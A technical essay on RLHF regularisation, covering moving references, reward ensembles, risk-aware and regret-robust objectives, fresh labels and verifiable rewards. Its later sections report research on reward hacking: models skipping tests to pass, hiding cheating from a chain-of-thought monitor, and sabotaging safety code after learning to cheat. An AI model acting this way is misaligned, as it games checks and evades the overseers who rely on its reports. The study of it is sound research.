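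They also applied the updates to IPO and to KTO, a related method that weights losses and gains differently. For summaries by Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, they report win-rate gains of 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. Each gain is the percentage of 500 comparisons with the ordinary method that the hard-update version won, minus the percentage it lost. TR-DPO, for example, won 49.4% and lost 41.0%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the results don't directly show what people would prefer. Sampling error alone is about 8 points either way, so the DPO gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

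The type of update mattered. With soft updates in the same setting, the modified method lost to ordinary DPO by 7.8 points and to ordinary IPO by 9.0. With hard updates, it also lost to ordinary DPO at 12 billion parameters, by 3.6 points.

Results were stronger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO, but by only 2.3 points for KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for the ordinary methods from an earlier paper whose set-up they had copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gains.

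They also measured how far 2.8-billion-parameter policies had moved from the original fine-tuned model. At small KL divergences, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At larger ones, GPT-4 rated the policies trained with moving references higher, and their best ratings came farther from the original model than those of the fixed-reference policies. This supports their view that moving away from the original reference isn't harmful in itself, although the ratings covered only 150 provocative prompts.

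### What limits drift when the reference moves

A moving reference limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. With a soft update at α = 0.6, the original reference's weights make up about 1% of the reference after five steps. The penalty then compares the policy with a version of itself from a few steps earlier.

The total effect is easiest to calculate for the KL-regularised objective. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum, the developer makes that policy the new reference, and training continues with the same reward. After k rounds, the policy is

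$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the original reference. This is exactly the policy that a single round would produce with β/k in place of β. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. The first round moves the policy 0.75 nats from its reference, and the second moves it 0.94 nats from the new one. A chart that tracked only these distances would look reassuring, but the final policy is 3.95 nats from the original reference. If the score of 4 is a mistake, the policy is also much worse than the original.

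Resetting the reference also removes the stopping points that some methods have. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split with an even reference, the DPO optimum at β = 1 matches the split. If the developer then resets the reference and trains on the same comparisons, the new optimum gives A about 84% of the time, and a third round raises that to about 93%. IPO's fixed target for the gap between log ratios also applies anew after each reset.

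Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum in each round. This calculation also can't explain why moving references gave better quality at the same distance from the original. In practice, the length of training, the learning rate and the number of resets limit total drift. A developer who wants a firm limit can keep the original reference and measure the divergence from it throughout training, or stop training when scores on an independent test of quality start to decline.

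In Bayesian terms, resetting the reference to the current policy turns the posterior into a new prior. This is correct when there is new evidence to learn from, such as fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. If the reward model and the comparisons stay the same, a reset counts the old evidence again and makes the policy more confident than it should be. The best time to replace a reference is therefore when people have judged the current policy to be better and the next round of training will use new judgements of its responses.

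## Correcting the reward instead of limiting the movement

Limiting how far the policy moves from its reference does not correct the reward model, whether the limit uses KL divergence or a stricter measure such as χPO's. Training still maximises the same imperfect score, only over a smaller set of policies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge for this reason.

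The earlier example of three responses supports these points. If the reward model wrongly scores the third response 4, a policy trained at β = 1 still raises that response's probability from 1% to 27%, the largest proportional increase of the three. A larger β makes the increase smaller but does not redirect it to the second response, which is the best one.

Wang and colleagues prefer correcting the reward to limiting how far the policy moves. This is difficult because a single reward model provides no way to tell which of its scores are well founded.

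### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task. The models should give similar scores to text like their training data, because that data constrains how they score it. Random differences in training tend to make their scores diverge on unfamiliar text, so wide disagreement is a sign that the scores may be unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average of the models' scores with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score. The other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average:

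$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

Here R̄ is the average of the k scores. Suppose three models score three responses as follows.

| Response | Scores | Average | Minimum | Variance | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 12.67 | 4.73 |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 4.93 |
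| C | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.93 |

A has the higher average, although one model gives it a very low score. Both cautious rules rank B higher. The variance rule does so for any λ above 1/12, but that threshold depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the averages and quadruples the variances. The minimum has no setting to tune, and it protects against overrating whenever at least one model doesn't overrate the response. If A really is excellent and the third model is mistaken, both cautious rules reject the best answer.

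Developers also have to put the models on a common scale first, because comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data. On a benchmark's reasoning questions, the median variance of their scores for the better answer was 4.44, on a scale of 1 to 20, while the median variance of the gap between the better and the worse answer was 0.01. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore a constant offset between models, and taking the minimum of the raw scores would mostly select whichever model scores everything low. On chat questions the two figures were 3.81 and 1.38, so the models also disagreed about which answer was better, or by how much.

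Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The main reward models had 44 million parameters each, the policy had 1.4 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With best-of-n up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats), ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under either of the cautious ways of combining the five scores, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

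Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not end it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold reward considerably. PPO with the ensemble therefore still required a limit on drift, but a much weaker one.

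Random label flips are a fairly easy test because they have no pattern for a policy to exploit. Real annotators, by contrast, share habits, such as preferring long answers, and every model in the ensemble would learn those. The five models also started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, differing only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

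Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of separately pretrained models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both did better than single models. Even separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response. If all three models in the table gave a fabricated citation a 9, the average and the minimum would both be 9 and the variance would be zero.

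Pretraining takes the most compute, so the better kind of ensemble also takes more compute to build. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a related reward-model design, lists substitutes that need less: several output layers on one shared network, several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters), or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. It cites a comparison in which the adapters protected better against reward hacking than the shared network with several output layers. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since members that share more of their network are less likely to make different mistakes.

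### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee and colleagues instead use disagreement to penalize shifts in probability more heavily where the score is uncertain, without changing the ranking of responses.

Let d_i be the change in the probability of response i, so that the changes add up to zero. For small changes, the KL divergence from the reference is roughly half the sum of d_i²/π_ref(i). Movement is therefore expensive when a response is rare under the reference, however reliable its score may be. Banerjee and colleagues replace rarity with the variance σ_i² of the score's error. If errors on different responses are independent, the policy maximises

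$$\sum_i R_i d_i - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 d_i^2$$

and the solution is

$$d_i = \frac{R_i - c}{\beta\,\sigma_i^2}$$

where c is the average score weighted by 1/σ², which makes the changes cancel out.

In the table above, an equal penalty for every response would take probability from C and give 80% of it to A and 20% to B. With the ensemble's variances as the penalties, c is 4.05, and A gets about 10% and B about 90%. A still gains probability because its average score is above c. The variance rule would have scored A below B.

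The researchers define risk as the chance that training on the noisy scores R_i leaves the policy no better than its reference. They prove that if the errors are normally distributed and the update is small enough that no probability reaches zero, no quadratic penalty has a lower risk than the variance penalty. Let v be the change that the true rewards r would have produced under a given penalty. By symmetry, the true gain from training on the noisy scores has the same sign as ΣR_i v_i. That sum is normally distributed with mean Σr_i v_i and, for independent errors, variance Σσ_i²v_i², so the risk depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation, and falls as that ratio rises. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when v_i is proportional to (r_i − c)/σ_i², where c is now the weighted average of the true rewards, and the variance penalty produces this v.

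In one simulation with 100 responses and a very uneven reference, the KL-style penalty had a risk of 41%, compared with 6% for the variance penalty. The simulation put the KL-style penalty at a disadvantage because the simulated uncertainties were unrelated to how rare a response was. In real preference data, rare responses usually have the fewest comparisons, so penalizing rare responses also partly accounts for uncertainty.

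Because nobody can compute the exact solution over every possible text, the practical version, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), uses (R − c)/σ² as the reward and keeps PPO's usual KL limit. This change loses the guarantee. In an exact test with 16 candidate responses per prompt and an uneven reference, RAPO closed only about half the gap between ordinary PPO and the optimum. Banerjee and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models with RAPO, estimating σ² from 20 reward models. The table gives the chance that the trained policy was worse than its reference, according to a separate gold model.

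| Policy | Permitted drift | Ordinary PPO | PPO with variance penalty | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

For Qwen, loosening the limit made ordinary PPO much more likely to fail but left RAPO's failure rate about the same. This is the pattern one would hope for from a corrected reward, although it is much weaker for Pythia. The measure counts only how often training fails, so a method can do well on it while barely improving the policy.

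RAPO divides by the variance σ², which is tiny when all the reward models overrate a response by the same amount. It then moves the policy towards that response faster than ordinary training would. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues describe are therefore worse for RAPO than for a plain average.

### The worst reward and the worst regret

Robust optimisation doesn't ask how likely each error is. It takes a set of rewards that might be the true one and prepares for the worst of them. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum does this response by response, with a handful of candidates. Wang and colleagues consider every list of scores whose total difference from the reward model's scores is at most a budget δ. (They start from distributions of rewards and a Wasserstein distance between them, but only the average reward of each response matters, so the problem reduces to this.)

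The standard approach, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), maximises the lowest average reward the policy could turn out to have. The worst case subtracts the whole budget from the policy's most common response, so the policy maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

Wang and colleagues instead minimise the largest possible regret, the shortfall from the best available policy. They call this distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). The largest regret is

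$$\delta + \max_i (r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

and one worst case adds the whole budget to a single response that has a high score and too little probability.

We can return to the three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 4, without a reference policy, and set δ to 4. This δ is just large enough to allow for the third response really being worth 0.

| Policy | Second response | Third response | Lowest possible average reward | Largest possible regret |
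|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DRO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DRRO | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

DRO splits its probability between responses, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 but could fall far short of the best possible reward if the third response is as good as it looks or better. DRRO puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring response and a little on the runner-up. As δ grows, it moves more probability away from the top response and includes more of the others, approaching equal probabilities when δ is very large.

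Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every response correctly, even if it badly distorts the gaps between them, the DRRO policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy. The theorem doesn't cover the case where the ranking is wrong at the top, which is when over-optimisation is most harmful. In the example, if the third response's score of 4 is a mistake and its true reward is 0, DRO earns 0.5 and DRRO earns 0.125. The argument for DRRO therefore depends on how often real reward models get their top-scoring responses right.

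The practical algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. DRRO adds a bonus that favours sampled responses with high scores and low current probability. It also enlarges the budget as the policy moves away:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}$$

KL divergence thus comes back as a gauge of how much to doubt the reward, although the training objective has no penalty on it.

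The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's best gain in gold score over the starting policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gold gain at peak | Proxy gain at that point | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
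| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

A peak score is what a developer would get by stopping at exactly the right moment, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. The table is therefore a reasonable test of the opening objection. Stopping at the peak gained 1.27 with an uncorrected reward and 1.43 with a corrected one, a modest improvement of about 13%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far. DRRO also used information that may be hard to get in practice. The researchers estimated its starting budget from the gold model's scores on a small set of prompts, and tuned other settings on held-out prompts with a stronger reward model as judge. A developer would need human ratings for both steps.

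The ensembles did worse than a single reward model here, and the variance penalty made almost no difference in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments. Both results conflict with Coste and colleagues' finding that cautious ensembles always matched or beat single models. Both come from researchers who were testing a rival method and had less reason to tune the ensembles carefully. Coste and colleagues saw their biggest gains with small reward models and noisy labels, so ensembles may help less when the reward model is already fairly accurate.

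### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

None of these corrections adds information about what people want. If people are available to judge new responses, the ensemble's disagreement can show where their judgements are most needed, so the responses that a cautious method would avoid become good ones to ask about.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, set up this search as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. One language model, the Leader, answers a prompt. A second, the Follower, is given the answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then predict which of the two answers people would prefer. Training rewards the Follower for high variance among the predictions and the Leader for low variance, so the Leader learns to give answers for which it is hard to find an alternative that makes the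 models disagree. Each player also has a KL penalty. At equilibrium, the Follower multiplies its reference probabilities by exp(variance/τ), where τ is the penalty's strength. This is the solution of the KL-regularised objective with variance in place of reward.

Disagreement among the preference models was a moderately good guide to error. Another language model acted as the oracle that decided which answer was better. On held-out comparisons, the preference models' average prediction matched the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases with the least disagreement, and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Disagreement misses some errors because the models can agree on the wrong answer.

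The case for the game itself is weaker. Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of the untrained models' comparisons exceeded. After training, 33.7% exceeded it, and the share of all comparisons that were confirmed errors above it rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But the untrained models produced more errors overall, 34.3% compared with 19.4% for the trained ones. Human labels usually cost far more than generated text, so errors found per label is the better measure. Above the threshold, 29.7% of the trained models' comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% of the untrained models'. A developer could apparently find more errors per label by generating a lot of text from the untrained models and sending people only the comparisons with the most disagreement.

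The errors the game finds may still be different and more useful. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether correcting these errors makes the preference models more reliable, and they name repeated rounds of annotation and retraining as the next step.

### Fresh labels

The most direct way to correct the reward model is to have people compare the current policy's responses and retrain it on the results. In the earlier example, the policy learned to fabricate citations in 60% of its responses. Only 2% of pairs from the reference could have revealed the flaw, compared with 48% of pairs from the new policy.

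Adding comparisons from the new policy moves the region where the reward model can be trusted. The coverage coefficient, which averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the data's over the policy's own responses, shows why. With data from the reference alone, the new policy's coefficient is about 36. If developers add an equal number of comparisons from the new policy, fabricated citations make up 30.5% of the pooled responses and the coefficient falls to 1.4. The policy is then close to the middle of the data instead of at its edge, so it can move again before the reward model's scores become unreliable.

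*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested several ways of correcting the reward. A 410-million-parameter policy went through four rounds of training, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Beyond a distance of about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies had fallen below zero. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model still had positive scores at that distance.

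Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, though some of that advantage must come from having four times as much data. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts had the same amount of data as the first-round model, which was trained on the original policy's responses, and still did much better. This is clearer evidence that labeling the current policy's responses helps.

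The study also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards during training. Each round restarted from the fine-tuned model, so the policy first approached the kind of responses that the gold model had just labelled and then moved past them. The two distributions then grew further apart again, most quickly in the first round. The range of responses on which the proxy could be trusted had shifted but was still limited, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds whatever the researchers tried.

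With the 70-million-parameter reward models used in most of the tests, averaging the scores or the weights of successive models gave no clear improvement over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, ensembles of successive models came close to the results from pooled data.

When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that over-optimised in the second round never recovered, even with new labels. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, probably because its responses had become too uniform for further training to improve them. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies' weights helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. A developer who plans to collect fresh labels therefore still has a reason to stop each round early.

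### What fresh labels cost

Each round needs new human work, and training has to wait for it. Pooling the data also adds computation, because the reward model trains on one batch in the first round, two in the second and so on. Over four rounds, that makes ten batches instead of four. The human labour costs more than the computation, which is why researchers keep looking for repairs that need only more reward models.

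The other main weakness is that raters can share a mistake. These experiments hide it because the gold model labels consistently, and its own scores wouldn't reveal if it had been misled. Ordinary disagreement among people is a small problem. Suppose 100 pairs come from the policy that fabricates citations, so that about 48 contain exactly one fabricated citation. If raters choose the honest response 75% of the time, they vote about 36 to 12 against fabrication, which is enough for a reward model to learn from. If they don't check the citations and find the fabricated ones impressive, the vote could just as easily be 36 to 12 the other way, and every model in an ensemble would learn the error.

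## Verifiable rewards and training without a reference penalty

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, a step that human raters may skip. The program compares a mathematics answer with a known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 (or −1) for a failure. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become a standard way to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Many developers who use RLVR have removed the KL penalty.

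### The case for large drift

If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, a policy that always solves it must diverge from the reference by at least log(1/p) nats. The divergence equals this minimum if the policy keeps the correct responses in their old proportions, because the probability of each then rises by a factor of 1/p. The minimum is 0.7 nats for a problem that the reference solves half the time, 6.9 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts, and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million. A limit of 5 nats would cap the success rate on the once-in-a-thousand problem at about 80%. If the check that assigns the reward is always right, losing the other 20% does not protect against reward errors, because there are none.

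*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduces a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, gives the clearest argument for dropping the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the reference for a learned reward model to remain accurate. A rule that compares answers is not learned from data, so it should be as accurate far from the reference as near it. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model during training.

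*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, argues more briefly that the reference penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long chains of thought can move far from its starting point. This argument is weaker, because a policy can move far even when it shouldn't.

Neither argument covers the other reasons for a penalty, which are to preserve old skills and keep training stable. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on both in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen base models directly with PPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL term, and report stable training at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 83.3 to 84.9.

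### Experiments that isolate the penalty

*DAPO*'s main result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL term. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30 on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, with ordinary GRPO and 50 with all of *DAPO*'s changes. The paper also adds changes one at a time, but it doesn't test the removal of the KL term separately.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the KL terms separately by training a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of a KL term in the loss and a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. The version with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses grew longest. A Llama model also performed best without the KL loss. The paper shows these results as training curves without final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

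*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, with a longer response limit in each. They used β = 0.001 in the first stage, then continued from the same checkpoint with β at either 0.001 or 0. With the penalty, the divergence from the original model fell quickly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved after that. They used no penalty in any training stage for their released models.

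This result is surprising, because β = 0.001 is tiny. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty should cost almost nothing. One likely reason for the strong pull is that group-normalised rewards give no signal on a prompt where every response passes or every response fails, while the KL term still acts on it. Another is the way the program estimates the divergence. For each sampled token, the Skywork loss includes

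$$k_3 = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this equals KL(π_θ‖π_ref), because u averages 1. But the program differentiates k₃ as if the choice of tokens did not also depend on θ, and obtains (1 − u)∇log π_θ. The average of ∇log π_θ under the policy is zero, which leaves

$$-\sum \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

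The training update therefore follows the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference's tokens. This heavily penalizes the policy if it stops producing any token that the reference often produces, including those that begin the reference's usual mistakes.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with β = 0.1. Three ways of applying the penalty that give the correct gradient all worked better than putting k₃ in the loss, both on mathematics and on other tasks. So the experiments that used k₃ probably overstate how much a well-implemented penalty hurts performance. They still seem to be right that it can hurt, since *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimator and still reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

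*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a penalty with β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy stayed far below that of the paper's own method, which varies the prompt templates instead.

### Who dropped the penalty

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, found both verifiable rewards and training without a reference penalty in use by May 2025. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert describes the newer models for tool use.

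| Model or training recipe | Year | Penalty for distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5, Light-R1, Logic-RL | 2025 | Kept |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1, SRPO, MiMo | 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Varied by domain, weak or absent for mathematics |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 2025–2026 | None, and no reference policy |
| TMax (for agents that use a computer terminal) | 2026 | None, after tests of a small one |

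DeepSeek relaxes the penalty by domain, which fits the argument from accurate checks. Other developers seem to set β = 0 as a general habit. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used no KL penalty when training a 35-billion-parameter model to grade mathematical proofs, although the reward came from another language model that judged the grading. The argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* doesn't cover this case, because a learned judge can lose accuracy as the policy moves.

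Some methods adjust the penalty instead of removing it. *expo* (2026) changes β according to the policy's average accuracy on the current batch. *KairosVL* (2026) compared using a KL penalty in both rounds of training, in neither, and in only the first for a time-series model, and found that dropping it for the reasoning round improved generalisation. Adjusting β predates RLVR. Lambert describes a controller, from the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, that raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowered it by up to 2% when it was below. Such a controller keeps the policy near the target divergence, which people still have to choose.

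### Clipping limits a different distance

Papers on RLVR often blur two limits on movement. The KL penalty measures distance from the original reference policy. Clipping, which PPO and GRPO both use, measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

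where A is the advantage and π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. If A is positive, raising a token's probability stops improving the objective once ρ reaches 1 + ε. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit starts again from there.

*DeepTool* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero and describes clipping as preventing too much deviation from the reference policy. Clipping can't do that, because its limit applies to each batch separately. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.95 over 25 batches without crossing the limit in any of them.

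Within a single batch, clipping restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* points out that a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is no effective limit. Common tokens therefore gain probability more easily, and the policy's entropy collapses as its responses become nearly identical. *DAPO* maintains more variety by raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower limit at 0.8. Giving rare tokens more room to rise makes sense when a rare response is a better proof, but less sense with an unreliable reward model, whose largest errors tend to be on rare responses.

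Hu and colleagues trained with neither limit in effect. They updated the policy only once per batch, so each update started from the policy that had written the responses, and every ratio equalled 1. The Skywork researchers found that one update per batch gave the best final results. When they made two or four updates per batch, entropy collapsed faster and test scores were lower, even though clipping was active.

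### Why tool use brought the second limit back

When agents use tools, it is hard to keep training them on data from the current policy. A single attempt may involve more than 20 turns, in which the model runs commands and reads their output. Waiting for the slowest attempt would leave hardware idle, so developers update the policy while attempts are still in progress. The beginning of an attempt may then come from an older policy than its end. The software that generates text also calculates slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights.

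Small differences add up over a long attempt. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each token. Over 10,000 tokens, the sum of these differences has a standard deviation of 1, so the two probabilities for the whole attempt typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. The trainer may then reinforce an attempt as if the current policy had been much more or less likely to produce it.

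Lambert reports that in TMax, which he co-wrote, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty towards the reference made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. He argues that training now fails because of drift from the sampling policy, and that drift from the starting model matters less.

Newer methods therefore discard tokens on which the sampling and training policies disagree too much. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio with the difference between the two policies' probabilities. If a token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, far outside the usual clipping range, but the difference is only 0.001. If it goes from 0.50 to 0.59, the ratio is 1.18, within the range, although the difference is much larger, at 0.09. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use other rules for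 the same purpose.

These limits make each update more likely to increase the reward. They offer no protection if the reward is wrong, because a long series of such updates can still produce a policy that exploits the error.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

A check can make mistakes and still be a good training signal. Suppose it accepts a correct response with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b, and its mistakes don't depend on anything else about the response. The average reward is a for correct responses and b for incorrect ones, and the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^((a−b)/β). Training favours correct responses as long as a is greater than b. Skywork's researchers saw something similar when they added problems whose recorded answers might be wrong. Early progress was slightly slower, and performance over the first 900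 steps was nearly the same.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a policy can learn the pattern. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of passing responses that are hacks. The reward depends only on p, while the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the reward rises by a third but the share of correct responses falls from 42% to 40%.

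In small simulations, the outcome depended on what share of the passing responses were hacks when training began. When the share was one tenth, reward and correctness rose together. At three tenths, correctness rose and then fell, as gold reward does when a policy over-optimises a reward model. At one half, correctness fell throughout.

They then tested a language model with half a billion parameters on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint passed the check. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

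The experiment made hacking unusually easy because the hint supplied the exploit and fine-tuning taught the model to use it, so the results are better evidence of how complete the failure can be than of how often it happens.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody could detect this failure from the training record alone. If two worlds have the same check, prompts and training algorithm, they produce the same responses, rewards, gradients and divergences, even if every passing response is correct in one world and some are hacks in the other. An alarm that used only these data would go off equally often in both. In practice, people can look at the responses, which gives them new information about correctness that the theorem doesn't cover.

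Even an accurate check can reward the wrong thing if developers handle its results badly. The Skywork researchers initially limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of responses reached the limit unfinished and scored zero. In one experiment, they left these responses out of the training update to avoid penalizing good reasoning for its length. Accuracy then rose among finished responses, but more and more responses never finished, and overall accuracy fell. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking, although the program that compared answers had made no mistake.

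### Cheating on tests

Software tests give a policy more to exploit, because the policy's own code runs alongside them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. Another language model could detect much of the cheating by reading the chain of thought. But when the researchers added this monitor's verdict to the reward, the monitor became another learned proxy that the policy over-optimised. After prolonged training, the policy still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its chain of thought.

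Cheating on tests can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompts. They then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although they had not rewarded either behavior. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

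Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misalignment, although it still learned to cheat. The models trained with and without this instruction had both moved towards the same exploits, so their total drift from the reference would probably not have shown which one was dangerous. The model was deliberately taught about exploits and trained on tasks chosen because they were vulnerable, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

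In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and they come from an evaluation, so they don't show what caused the cheating. But a developer who trained on checks that missed such cheating would be rewarding much of the behaviour that accounts for the gap between the two estimates.

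### Would a KL penalty have prevented it?

With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of every passing response by the same factor, e^(1/β). The odds of a hack that passes against a correct response are therefore the same as under the reference, whatever the value of β.

Take a hard problem that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts and hacks once in 100.

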